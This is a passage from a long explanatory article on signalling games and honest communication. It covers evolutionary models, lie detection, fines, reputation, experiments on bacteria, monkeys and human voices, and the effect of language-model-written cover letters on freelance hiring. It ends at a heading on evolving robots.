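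Martínez and Godfrey-Smith suggest that the mixtures also create a kind of common interest. At one point in the cycle, signal A means state 2 about 31% of the time and state 3 the rest of the time, and receivers respond with act 1 in 36% of cases and act 2 in 64%. Averaged over the two states, this response gives senders a payoff of 40.3 and receivers 44.7, while act 3 would give them 38.4 and 40.4. Both sides are better off with the mixed response after A, and both do better with act 3 after B. They agree about these combinations even though they disagree about each state on its own. The agreement is temporary, because either side can change the combinations by changing its behaviour.

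In another game with C = 0, populations changed in an apparently chaotic way, and about half the time signals revealed the state perfectly and receivers used all of that information. This result depended on strategies that almost vanished and later returned. Perfect signalling no longer appeared when the researchers treated a strategy as extinct once its share fell below one in ten billion, which is less than one user in a population of a billion.

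When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added mutation, giving each individual a 0.5% chance of switching to another strategy, no population at C = 0 was still communicating at the end of its run. At higher values of C, communication still became more common as interests converged. Huttegger and colleagues warn that small changes to replicator dynamics can have such large effects in signalling games. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith allowed every strategy to mutate into every other, and they leave open whether communication at C = 0 could survive more restricted mutation.

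### Chaos without an informative equilibrium

The philosopher Elliott Wagner had already found in 2012 that information can pass between complete opponents. He studied a zero-sum signalling game with free signals and payoffs like those of rock, paper, scissors. In the simplest such game, the sender sees whether rock, paper or scissors has come up, and the receiver tries to choose the one that beats it. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 if they tie.

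This game has no equilibrium in which signals are informative. Suppose a signal made the three states unequally likely. The average payoffs of the receiver's three acts always add up to zero, so if they aren't all zero, at least one is positive. The receiver could choose that act and gain on average, and the sender would lose. But a sender who always sends the same signal averages zero whatever the receiver does, so senders would stop being informative.

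Under replicator dynamics, populations don't settle at an equilibrium. Senders move away from habits that receivers have learned to exploit, and receivers then adapt to the new habits. Wagner showed that the resulting paths are chaotic, so two populations that start almost the same can soon behave quite differently. At most moments, senders use a given signal more often in some states than in others, so the signals carry some information.

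In the long run, neither side benefits from this information. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy that neither dies out nor takes over must earn the population's average payoff over time. Senders who always use the same signal earn zero in this game, so the long-run average payoff is zero for senders as a whole, and it is also zero for receivers.

### What happens in a finite population?

This endless pursuit may depend on the infinite population that replicator dynamics assumes. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) examined a simpler game between opponents. A sender sees a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies. The receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins by guessing the toss correctly, and otherwise the sender wins.

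Lying spreads when more than half of receivers believe the reports, and disbelief spreads when more than half of senders lie. The replicator equations therefore predict that the shares of liars and believers will oscillate permanently around 50%. If both shares start at 60% and both sides have equal stakes, the share of liars moves between 36% and 64%, and the reports never carry more than about 0.06 bits.

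Vieira and Fontanari then simulated finite populations in which each player sometimes copies a more successful player in the same role. These populations followed the predicted path for about one oscillation and then drifted away. Eventually one strategy died out among the senders or receivers, and the other side adapted to the strategies that remained. Every population ended with all senders using the same strategy, and likewise all receivers. The average time to reach this state grew only in proportion to population size.

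The side with less at stake usually won, and in very large populations it was practically certain to win. Players copy each other more readily when the gap between winning and losing is large, so the side with higher stakes changes faster and tends to lose one of its strategies first. If all senders become liars, for instance, receivers can learn to disbelieve every report and win every time.

This casts doubt on whether chaotic signalling like Wagner's would last in a real population, but the reports in this game still carry information after the oscillations stop. A sender who always lies about a coin reveals as much as one who always tells the truth, so the reports carry a full bit in all four possible final states, far more than during the oscillations in the example. Even receivers who are wrong every time are responding to that information. The reports always end up carrying a full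 bit because senders in this game can't ignore the coin. If they could say "heads" whatever the result, a population could also end up with reports that carry no information.

The slower side's victory also depends on the absence of mutation. Suppose all senders lie and all receivers believe them. A single receiver who started to disbelieve would win every round, and under the model's copying rule all the other receivers would eventually do the same. Senders would then lose every round until one tried telling the truth. If such mutations were very rare and equally frequent on both sides, senders and receivers would each win about half the time, whichever side had more at stake.

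## What can receivers do besides ignoring a signal?

When employers in the applicant game reject everyone, honest applicants lose far more than liars do. Other responses hurt liars more than honest senders, but each needs something the basic game lacks, such as a small cost of signalling, or a way to check claims or remember who made them.

### Paying less attention

Suppose making the claim costs 0.1. In the hybrid equilibrium at that cost, employers earn 0.6 on average. Now suppose a mailroom loses half of all claims at random, and employers accept exactly the applicants whose claims arrive. A weak applicant who lies gains 0.2 half of the time, an average of 0.1, which equals the cost of the claim. If the mailroom loses slightly more than half, weak applicants would lose on average by lying, so only strong applicants make the claim.

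Employers' average payoff is now about 0.8, because they hire nearly half of the strong applicants and none of the weak ones. Applicants do about as well as before, with payoffs of 0.4 for the strong and 0.8 for the weak.

Employers must not be able to recover the lost claims. Once only strong applicants make the claim, an employer would want to accept all of them, and lying would be worthwhile again. Without the mailroom, employers would have to commit to rejecting half of the applicants they know to be strong.

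Whitmeyer's *Strategic Inattention in the Sir Philip Sidney Game* applies this idea to begging chicks. In the earlier example, begging was honest only if it cost at least 0.25. If a parent notices only 40% of begging, a healthy chick gains 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 on average from begging and a needy one gains 0.26, so a cost just above 0.1 is enough to keep begging honest. In the hybrid equilibrium, parents also feed 40% of begging chicks, but most healthy chicks beg too. Whitmeyer shows that some degree of inattention is always at least as good for the parent as full attention, and sometimes leaves the chick no worse off.

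Inattention can also help receivers who would otherwise trust everyone. In *Bayesian Elicitation*, Whitmeyer (2019) describes an executive who must decide whether to close a branch that is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable but wants it to stay open either way. The manager would rather buy new equipment only for a viable branch, but would buy it for a failing one to keep it open. If the executive watches these purchases, managers of failing branches buy equipment too, so the executive learns nothing, keeps every branch open and is right 2/3 of the time.

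Suppose instead that a neutral middle manager watches the purchases and, when a branch buys nothing, reports trouble half the time. The manager of a failing branch then does equally well by buying or not buying, so has no reason to imitate the others. The executive closes half of the failing branches and is right 5/6 of the time.

Inattention can't rescue free signals, because the response rate that deters lying falls to zero along with the cost of the claim.

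### Checking claims

*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) adds lie detection to the game in which a referee wants each applicant to get a job harder by b than the employer would choose. Each reference now gives an exact number. If the number is false, the employer finds out with probability p, and the employer never mistakes a true reference for a false one.

An honest referee still loses b². A lying referee faces a gamble between the job that matches the false number and the job the employer offers after detecting a lie. If these jobs are a distance D apart, the referee's average loss is at least p × (1 − p) × D², the variance of the gamble. The employer can make D large by responding to a detected lie with a job at one end of the scale. Working through every possible lie gives these ranges:

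| Bias b | Most messages possible without detection | Detection chances that allow complete honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.0% to 99.7%, or 100% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 4.2% to 98.4%, or 100% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 20% to 87%, or 100% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 50%, or 100% |

When b is 0.05, a referee can gain at most 0.0025 by lying. A job that misses by half the scale lowers the referee's payoff by 0.25, a hundred times as much, so a 1% chance of detection is enough to deter lying.

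Detection can also be too likely, because referees can then lie in order to get caught. Suppose b is 0.2, p is 95%, and a referee says 0.39. If the employer responded to this lie, when detected, with a job at 0, a referee whose applicant has ability 0 would gain by telling it. That referee wants a job at 0.2. Honesty brings a job at 0, while the lie brings either the same job or, if undetected, one at 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.2. The employer therefore has to respond to the detected lie with a job at the top of the scale. But a referee whose applicant has ability 0.8 wants that job, and can get it 95% of the time by saying 0.39.

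If detection is certain, the employer can respond to every lie with a job at 0, and complete honesty is possible again. Balbuzanov shows that complete honesty is also possible whenever p is high enough, if referees can give ranges instead of exact numbers.

These equilibria depend on receivers responding in extreme ways to a detected lie, which Bayes' rule permits because nobody lies in equilibrium. A real employer who caught a referee lying might reasonably assume the referee had exaggerated a little and adjust the job only slightly, which would deter lying much less.

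In the applicant game, employers have no extreme response. The worst they can do to a weak applicant who lies is decline, and they would also decline a weak applicant who told the truth. So unless employers detect every lie, a weak applicant still gains by lying.

### How senders adapt to detectors

Weak detection can increase lying. Suppose an agency wants employers to hire as many applicants as possible. It recommends all the strong ones and publicly commits to recommending a fixed share of the weak ones. Without detection, employers accept its recommendations as long as that share is at most two-thirds.

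If employers detect 20% of the false recommendations, they can place more trust in the rest, so the agency can recommend 83% of weak applicants. Employers reject the fifth they detect and still hire as many weak applicants as before. They benefit only when they detect more than a third of the lies, because the agency is then already recommending every weak applicant and cannot lie more. Ederer and Min (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, find more generally that senders lie more as detection improves, and that weak detection changes neither side's payoff. When Samad and Rentschler, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, tested this on people, senders did not lie more as detection improved, perhaps because they dislike lying.

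Real detectors also raise false alarms. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) includes false alarms in a model where the sender always wants the receiver to choose the wrong act. In its example, a company's network contains real computers and honeypots, which are decoys that record what intruders do. The company can disguise either kind as the other, and an intruder decides whether to attack.

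More accurate detection can help the deceiver, such as a company that places honeypots among its real computers. If one computer in ten is a honeypot, an intruder with a poor detector ignores its warnings and attacks everything. An intruder with a better detector acts on the warnings and leaves alone some real computers that were flagged by mistake. This helps the company because an attack on a real computer harms it much more than the discovery of a honeypot.

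The balance between missed lies and false alarms affects how often senders tell the truth. Suppose both mistakes are equally bad for the receiver, and neither state is so common that the receiver ignores the detector. If the detector flags 90% of lies and 30% of true messages, 75% of messages are true in equilibrium. If it flags 70% of lies and 10% of true messages, 25% are true. The receiver still chooses the right act 75% of the time with either detector, because a receiver who knows that most messages are false can learn as much from them as from mostly true ones.

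### Making liars pay

In the applicant game with free claims, suppose that all employers trust the claim unless they catch a lie. They catch each lie with probability d, and the liar then pays a fine f. If a caught liar still gets the job, lying earns 1 − d × f, compared with 0.8 for silence, so it stops paying when

d × f > 0.2

If employers reject the liars they catch, those liars lose the 0.2 as well, and the condition becomes d × (f + 0.2) > 0.2.

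| Chance of catching a lie | Fine needed if caught liars are still accepted | Fine needed if they are declined |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0 |

A high fine can make up for infrequent detection, but only if liars can pay it. For comparison, getting the job is worth 1 to a strong applicant.

If checks make no mistakes, honest applicants lose nothing, like the strong applicants who already had a portfolio. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows that only lies need to carry a penalty.

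Receivers can punish exaggeration if they can verify the signal. A male sparrow's black throat patch advertises his fighting ability and takes little to produce. Other sparrows can test the claim by starting a fight, and they attack birds that exaggerate. A peahen, by contrast, can't check a male's genetic quality before mating, so his tail has to be costly to be a reliable signal. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict cost-free signals where interests coincide or receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

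They also argue that language depends on receivers punishing false statements. Suppose someone asks a relative for food by combining "goat" or "apple" with "one" or "two". If the effort of saying each word kept people honest, "two" would have to take enough effort to stop people from asking for a second goat they didn't need. That would be too much effort for requesting two apples. Listeners can instead punish a speaker for a false sentence as a whole, and can ignore harmless falsehoods. A buyer may sue a car dealer who overstates a car's fuel economy, but not one who understates it.

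Honest senders also lose out when receivers make mistakes. Suppose employers check 10% of claims, fine liars 1.8, and wrongly judge one in five of the strong applicants they check to be lying. Then 2% of strong applicants lose the job and pay the fine, which lowers the group's average payoff by about 0.06. Lachmann and colleagues make the same point about sparrows, which would often get into harmful fights if they misread each other's patches, even if every patch were accurate.

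If the penalty grows with the size of the lie, some information can get through even though senders exaggerate. Kartik finds in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that senders in low states reveal the state exactly, while those in high states share messages. In the referee's case, employers could correct for exaggeration until the referee ran out of stronger praise.

### Who pays for checking?

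Suppose a check always reveals the truth and costs an employer 0.1. With a fine of 1.8, employers need to check just over 10% of claims to deter every liar. This costs them about 0.01 per claim, and their average payoff is 0.996.

But when nobody lies, an employer who stops checking saves money and loses nothing. Applicants respond to how often employers check on average, so each employer can benefit from the others' checks without checking. A check costs 0.1 and avoiding a bad hire is worth 1, so checking is worthwhile for an individual employer only when at least one claimant in ten is weak. This happens once 7.4% of weak applicants lie.

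Employers then average a payoff of 0.956. Free-riding reduces their payoff by 0.04, but they still get far more than the 0.6 they would get by declining everybody. In the earlier hybrid equilibrium, by contrast, employers gained nothing from the signal.

A higher fine wouldn't reduce lying at this equilibrium. Employers would check less often, and weak applicants would still lie at the rate that makes a check just worth its cost. Paying the fine to the employer who catches the liar would reduce lying, because each successful check would then be worth 2.8 instead of 1. Employers would find checking worthwhile when only one claimant in 28 was weak, and about 2.5% of weak applicants would lie.

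Lachmann and colleagues left open why animals or people would bother to punish liars. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, explored one possible answer, that punishment benefits the punisher. They simulated 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength. At the start, 85% of the agents lied about their strength. Fights revealed an agent's true strength, and winners took more from losers who had lied. The strongest caste, for example, took 75% of an honest loser's resources and all of a dishonest loser's.

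After two million encounters, lying had almost disappeared. When Clark and Kimbrough halved these percentages, the agents' initial resources and the amount they lost by fleeing, lying died out in the middle caste, but about a third of the strongest caste still lied. They suggest that honest and dishonest agents may coexist permanently under milder punishment. The evidence for this is limited, because lying in the strongest caste was still declining when the simulation ended. At a tenth of the original values, lying in that caste didn't change, but on average only one of its agents died per run, so selection had hardly any chance to act.

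Receivers can also leave the checking to a central authority. In *Transparent Tagging for Strategic Social Nudges on User-Generated Misinformation* (2024), a platform runs an imperfect detector and tags content with the result. Users' reactions to the tags determine the content provider's reputation, which gives the provider a reason to reduce misinformation. In this setting, the platform does best by honestly disclosing what its detector found. Users who rely on the tags instead of checking for themselves have to trust the platform's tagging.

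### Remembering who lied

If senders return, receivers can punish lies by withdrawing trust instead of imposing a fine. Suppose an agency presents one applicant per round and receives the applicant's payoff. It averages 0.88 per round if it is honest and employers trust it, and 0.48 if they decline all its applicants. A lie raises its payoff by 0.2 once, while losing trust lowers its average payoff by 0.4 in every later round. If employers catch each lie with probability d and never trust a caught agency again, the agency does at least as well by being honest when it expects at least 0.5 ÷ d more rounds. That is half a round if employers catch every lie, five rounds if they catch one in ten, and fifty if they catch one in a hundred.

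This punishment spares honest agencies, and employers lose little by imposing it if they can hire through another agency. As Lachmann and colleagues note, language also lets people share what they know about others' reliability, so a liar can lose the trust of people it has never met.

Reputation works much less well when a caught sender can return under a new name. If employers trust newcomers immediately, a caught agency loses only the price of a new identity, e, so lying is unprofitable only when d × e is above 0.2. Employers can instead ignore newcomers for a trial period. If they catch one lie in ten, the trial must last at least five rounds to deter an agency that values later rounds as much as the present one. But honest newcomers have to go through the same trial and lose 0.4 per round. When new identities are cheap, receivers therefore end up ignoring honest senders again because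 they can't tell them from liars. This problem is common online, where, as Pawlick and colleagues note, it is hard to assign responsibility and some parties don't interact repeatedly.

### When more messages don't help

*Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that even perfectly rational receivers who hear unlimited messages may be unable to work out whom to trust. Suppose an adviser tests a stock many times, each test is right 75% of the time, and the adviser reports every result. An honest adviser reports the results correctly, while a malicious one, who wants to trade against clients, reverses each of them.

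If 75% of the reports are favourable, either the stock is good and the adviser honest, or the stock is bad and the adviser malicious. Further reports don't help, because both explanations predict the same 75%. If g is the investor's initial probability that the stock is good and h the probability that the adviser is honest, then

P(good | 75% favourable) = g × h ÷ [g × h + (1 − g) × (1 − h)]

Two investors who both start with g at 40% can update in opposite directions after reading the same reports. One who puts h at 80% ends up 73% confident that the stock is good, while one who puts h at 30% ends up 22% confident.

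A salesperson who always wants clients to buy can also confuse them by making 75% of reports favourable whatever the tests show. Clients can still recognise a bad stock if most reports are unfavourable, because only an honest adviser would send that mix. Cheng and Hsiaw call the first pattern mirroring and the second mimicking.

Letting receivers pay to learn the truth doesn't stop either pattern, because only some of them find it worth the price and the sender can still mislead the rest. Concern for reputation can make mirroring less likely, but with some kinds of sender it leaves only babbling equilibria, in which messages carry no information. A regulator who suspects the adviser may do best to allow a single report. One test is wrong 25% of the time, and in those cases a malicious adviser who reports the opposite of the result tells the truth by accident.

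The investors in this model act only once and never see how the adviser's earlier recommendations turned out. If they could compare an adviser's past recommendations with the results, they would soon learn whether to believe that adviser or assume the opposite. A malicious adviser could prevent this by using a new name for each stock.

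## How do animals and people respond when signals are abused?

In the models, lying spreads as long as it benefits the liar. Receivers then respond less, which reduces that benefit. Whether liars return to honesty depends mainly on how much they lose by lying. Experiments can test each step, but few follow senders and receivers long enough to test the whole sequence.

### Bacteria that stopped signalling

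Bacteria reproduce so quickly that researchers can watch communication break down. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases a signal molecule that builds up as cells become crowded. Cells that take up enough of it produce enzymes that digest protein outside the cell. The digested protein feeds every cell nearby, including those that made no enzymes.

Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, grew this species in a medium where it needed the enzymes to grow well. Each population occupied ten tubes, and they started each tube with one, two or ten founding cell lines. After a day they mixed the contents of the tubes and picked new founders from the mixture, so tubes with more growth supplied more founders. They repeated this 20 times (about 120 generations), with five populations per treatment.

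A mutant line that makes no enzymes grows poorly in a tube with one founder, where nearly all cells are close relatives, but it can live off its neighbours' enzymes in a tube with ten founders. Populations with ten founders per tube evolved to produce less signal and less enzyme than their ancestor. Those with two founders showed no clear change, and those with one founder produced more of both.

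This supports the prediction that communication depends on common interest, but dishonest signalling didn't cause the breakdown. The mutants that spread signalled less and also responded less. An unreliable signal need not be why they responded less, since a cell that ignores even a perfectly accurate signal saves the resources needed to make enzymes.

Earlier theory had predicted something closer to lying, in which cells at intermediate relatedness would signal more than their neighbours but respond less, pushing the neighbours to make extra enzymes. To test whether this could benefit a cell, Popat and colleagues mixed normal cells with a few mutants that neither signalled nor responded. The mutants outgrew the normal cells, and adding synthetic signal increased their advantage. Yet the predicted strategy did not evolve in the main experiment. Popat and colleagues suggest this is because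 taking up the signal also makes a cell produce more of it, so a mutation that weakens the response tends to weaken signalling as well.

In another treatment, the researchers made the signal less informative by adding a synthetic version to tubes with one founder, so that its concentration no longer showed how crowded the cells were. These populations evolved to produce less signal of their own than populations without the addition, but their enzyme production did not differ. Here the senders cut back and the receivers did not, whereas in the applicant game employers stop responding and applicants keep making the claim.

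### False alarms over food

Tufted capuchin monkeys in Argentina give a call named a hiccup when they see a cat or a snake. Low-ranking monkeys also give it when there is no predator, near food that a dominant monkey controls. Listeners sometimes run higher into the trees, and the caller can then take the food. But in a study by Brandon Wheeler, monkeys ignored 70.5% of the hiccups they heard while competing over bananas.

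Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, studied how the monkeys decide which calls to ignore. They first compared the sound of false alarms with that of calls given to predators, mostly models. When they allowed for differences between individual callers, a statistical test sorted the calls no better than chance.

Researchers played recordings of 12 predator alarms and 12 false alarms to monkeys that weren't competing for food. The monkeys looked around or fled in response to 10 of the predator alarms and 11 of the false ones. Monkeys therefore still respond to false alarms away from contested food, which suggests that they judge a call by the situation and not by its sound.

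This response is more selective than the employers' in the applicant game, because a monkey that distrusts hiccups only around bananas doesn't penalise honest callers elsewhere. However, the study doesn't show that deception caused the distrust, since monkeys competing for food may pay less attention to every call. It also didn't track whether callers gave fewer false alarms as listeners ignored more of them.

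Senders can also respond to distrust by changing the signal. Fork-tailed drongos, the birds that steal food from meerkats, can mimic the alarm calls of other species. Flower, Gribble and Ridley reported in *Science* in 2014 that drongos switch to a different alarm call when their victims stop reacting. When victims discount a call, it becomes less useful to the drongo, but the deception doesn't end. Similarly, a new secret handshake can replace one that exploiters have ruined.

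### Voices that exaggerate size

Longer vocal tracts produce lower resonances, so a voice gives some indication of a speaker's height. Pisanski and Reby (2021), in *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, recorded 20 men and 20 women saying vowels normally, then trying to sound larger and smaller. Ninety-seven listeners estimated the speakers' heights, then judged in a separate task whether each speaker was using a natural voice.

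When speakers tried to sound larger, listeners overestimated men's height by 3.4 cm and women's by 1.9 cm on average. When speakers tried to sound smaller, listeners underestimated the height of both by about 4 cm. In the second task, listeners classified each recording as natural, larger or smaller, and they were right 51% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. But their earlier height estimates had been most distorted for the altered voices that they now identified correctly.

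Pisanski and Reby then asked 98 new listeners to judge each voice for deception immediately before estimating the speaker's height. These listeners detected deception about as well as the first group, but altered voices distorted their estimates only about half as much. People can therefore discount a suspicious signal, but they do this much better when prompted to consider deception. Even with the prompt, speakers who exaggerated gained a little.

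The experiment can't show whether discounting makes exaggeration less common, because the speakers altered their voices on instruction and neither gained nor lost anything from the listeners' estimates.

The study does show that a signal can remain informative when everyone exaggerates. The correlation between men's real heights and listeners' estimates was 0.48 for exaggerated voices and 0.44 for natural ones. Taller men lowered their resonances further, so the exaggerated voices still differed, unlike the claims of job applicants who all say "I am strong". The result was weaker for women, whose correlation fell from 0.54 for natural voices to 0.35 for exaggerated ones. All these figures are imprecise because there were only about 20 speakers of each sex.

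### Do people lie as much as theory predicts?

In laboratory games where messages cost nothing to send, people often tell more truth, and believe more of what they hear, than equilibrium theory predicts. In their survey of this research, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point to moral motives that the payoffs don't include. They quote Adam Smith's remark that people feel shame at breaking the rule against lying even when the lie does no injustice. They also expect communication to be easier when players share a language, because messages then have an obvious meaning from the start.

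When some people tell the truth, it can be reasonable to believe a message even if many others lie. Blume, Lai and Lim describe a game with three equally likely states, numbered 1 to 3, and three matching acts. The sender and receiver each get 8 if the receiver's act matches the state. In states 2 and 3, the sender gets 9 and the receiver 5 if the receiver chooses the act one number lower. Every other combination gives both zero, so a sender wants to exaggerate by one step but no further.

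If all senders exaggerated by one step, the message "2" would always mean state 3. Suppose instead that a share h of senders always tell the truth and the rest exaggerate. The message "2" then means state 2 with probability h. On average, a receiver who takes it literally gets 8h + 5(1 − h), and one who corrects for exaggeration gets 8(1 − h). Taking it literally is better whenever h is above 3/11, or about 27%.

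A minority of honest senders is therefore enough to make believing the message the best response in this game. Receivers who seem too trusting may be responding sensibly to people who lie less than the theory assumes. The liars benefit from this trust, each getting 9 instead of 8 in states 2 and 3.

### Changing the price of a lie

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* directly tests whether costs keep people honest. 196 students in Budapest played 20-round games with changing partners. Half of the senders were high quality and half were low quality, and only they knew which they were. Every sender wanted a resource worth 1,200 forints. The receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

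Senders chose between two symbols with no built-in meaning. In some games both symbols cost the same. In others, one symbol cost everybody 1,500 forints more, and in the rest it cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more. In the table, honest senders are high-quality senders who used the expensive symbol and low-quality senders who used the cheap one. Receivers showed trust by giving the resource after the expensive symbol or refusing it after the cheap one.

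| Extra cost of one symbol | Honest choices by senders | Trusting choices by receivers | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 for everybody | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 66% | 58% |

The experimenters also varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the expensive symbol, paid nothing or received 100. Honesty ranged only from 57% to 60% across these conditions, and the differences weren't statistically significant. This supports the argument that honesty depends on what a lie would cost and not on what honest senders pay.

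When the extra cost differed by quality, receivers gave the resource to 80% of senders who used the expensive symbol and 36% of those who used the cheap one. The expensive symbol therefore brought in about 530 forints more on average, enough to justify an extra cost of 200 forints but not 1,500. Yet about 35% of high-quality senders weren't using it in the last rounds. They may have needed more than 20 rounds to learn that it was profitable.

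Receivers' trust rose along with senders' honesty, as the discounting step predicts. But the experiment doesn't test whether distrust makes liars honest. In the games where signals worked best, a lie cost 1,500 forints and could earn at most 1,200, so liars would have lost money even if every receiver had believed them.

When both symbols cost the same, high-quality senders favoured one symbol in half of the groups and the other symbol in the rest. Receivers gradually came to respond to the favoured symbol, but their decisions were no better than chance overall. These local codes are weak evidence of communication because the experimenters identified each group's favoured symbol from the results, so chance alone would produce some of the difference.

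Rubin and colleagues tested the hybrid equilibrium in the laboratory and found partly informative communication. They compared a game designed to have this equilibrium with one in which the players' interests matched. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* points out that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of paying for a signal from the effect of a lie costing more than the truth.

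### When tailored cover letters became almost free

Language models provided a test outside the laboratory by suddenly making it easier to produce a signal that employers relied on, the tailored cover letter. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief cover letter. A worker once had to read the job description and write a reply to it. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a language model has been able to write a tailored letter in seconds.

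Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. A language model scored each application letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent more time on an application wrote more tailored letters. Among those hired, workers with more tailored letters were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

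Galdin and Silbert measured how much employers valued tailoring by calculating how much a worker would have to lower their bid to improve their chance of being hired as much as tailoring did. Bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250.

| Measured on the platform | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
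| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

Employers discounted tailored letters but didn't ignore them. The value of one extra point in a letter's score fell by almost two-thirds, from about $9 to $3. It fell because differences in scores no longer predicted who would do the job well, even though scores varied more than before.

Employers began to give tailoring less weight soon after ChatGPT appeared, but workers kept tailoring their letters. Average tailoring scores rose sharply when the platform introduced its own writing tool in April 2023 and continued to rise afterwards. The free version of the applicant game predicts this, because workers save almost no effort by going back to generic letters. Tailoring also still helped them a little.

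Every sentence in a tailored letter may be true, but employers could no longer treat tailoring as evidence that a worker had made an effort. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer to write had lower tailoring scores.

A comparison over several years can also pick up other changes, such as the rise in the average number of applications per job from 29 to 63. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) focuses on the months around the tool's introduction. It analyses 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, and measures tailoring by the overlap in important words between a letter and the job description. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

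Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers who had previously written the least tailored letters. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers start with applicants) then fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it. Workers who wrote their own letters therefore seem to have lost part of the benefit of tailoring, as honest applicants do when employers stop trusting a claim. But some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead of the tool.

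Employers who had recently hired someone on the platform reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for other employers. Employers also gave more weight to workers' past records on the platform, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. Relying on these records makes sense when letters become less informative, but it may favour established workers over capable newcomers. The employers in the applicant game have no such records to use.

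*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardised passages that mattered less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people. That helps honest writers only if recruiters can identify their letters.

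### Who lost from cheaper letters?

Galdin and Silbert couldn't observe workers' abilities directly, so they used a model to estimate who would lose. They fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT, assuming more able workers find it easier to write a good application. They then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information.

| Simulated effect of removing all information from letters | Change |
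|---|---|
| Hiring of workers in the top fifth by ability | 19% less often |
| Hiring of workers in the bottom fifth by ability | 14% more often |
| Average pay for a job | 5% lower |
| Total benefit to workers | 4% lower |
| Total benefit to employers | Less than 1% higher |

Able workers lose in the simulation because they can no longer show that they are worth a higher price. They also tend to have higher costs, so it is harder for them to compete by bidding less. Employers hire less able people but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out for employers. In the applicant game, pay can't adjust, so nothing offsets employers' losses from worse decisions.

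These figures are for a more extreme case than the one Galdin and Silbert measured, in which employers still gave some weight to tailoring. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or pay in the first five months after the platform introduced its tool. The simulated shift towards less able workers could still have happened, because total hiring can stay the same while different people get the jobs, but there is no sign yet of the predicted fall in pay.

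### Why receivers go on responding

Employers in the applicant game stop trusting a claim when it is as likely to be false as true, because rejecting a strong applicant is as bad for them as accepting a weak one. But a monkey that flees from a false alarm loses some energy and perhaps a meal, while one that ignores a real predator can die.

Suppose that missing a true alarm costs M and reacting to a false one costs F. If p is the probability that an alarm is true, reacting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

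p > F ÷ (F + M)

| Cost of missing a true alarm, relative to reacting to a false one | Lowest share of true alarms that makes reacting worthwhile | False alarms that listeners will tolerate per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 9 times as high | 10% | 9 |
| 99 times as high | 1% | 99 |

Wheeler and Hammerschmidt note that this asymmetry makes alarm calls especially easy to exploit. Deceivers can send many false alarms before listeners would do better to ignore all alarms. Even if listeners correctly judge how often alarms are false, they may react to one that is probably false because the small chance that it is true matters more.

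The alarm still has to carry some information. If callers gave it equally often with and without a predator nearby, a listener would do best to behave the same way whether or not it heard the call, however dangerous it might be to miss a predator.

Listeners can also look around for danger instead of running away. In Wheeler's earlier study, capuchins that heard hiccups during competition for food fled less often than in other situations, but they looked around about as often. Looking around takes little effort and doesn't give the caller a chance to take the food.

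Suppose that a monkey loses 100 units if it ignores a real predator, while running away always loses it 10 units and keeps it safe. Looking around loses it 1 unit and reduces the expected loss from a real predator to 20. The monkey then does best to ignore an alarm if the chance that it is true is below about 1%, look around if the chance is between about 1% and 45%, and run if it is higher. If a thief's alarms fall within the middle range, the monkey will look up but won't leave its food.

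## Do robots and learning agents keep communicating when they compete?

Researchers can start robots and computer agents without any language and record every signal and response for hundreds of generations. This lets them follow both senders and receivers as communication appears and breaks down, which few experiments on animals or people do.

One method is artificial evolution. A robot's genome is a string of numbers that sets the strength of the connections between its sensors, motors and lights. Researchers start with random genomes, let the robots perform a task, and build the next generation from the best performers' genomes, with some recombination and random changes. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes how a few hundred generations can produce robots that avoid collisions, or that hunt and evade one another.

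### Robots that gave away their food

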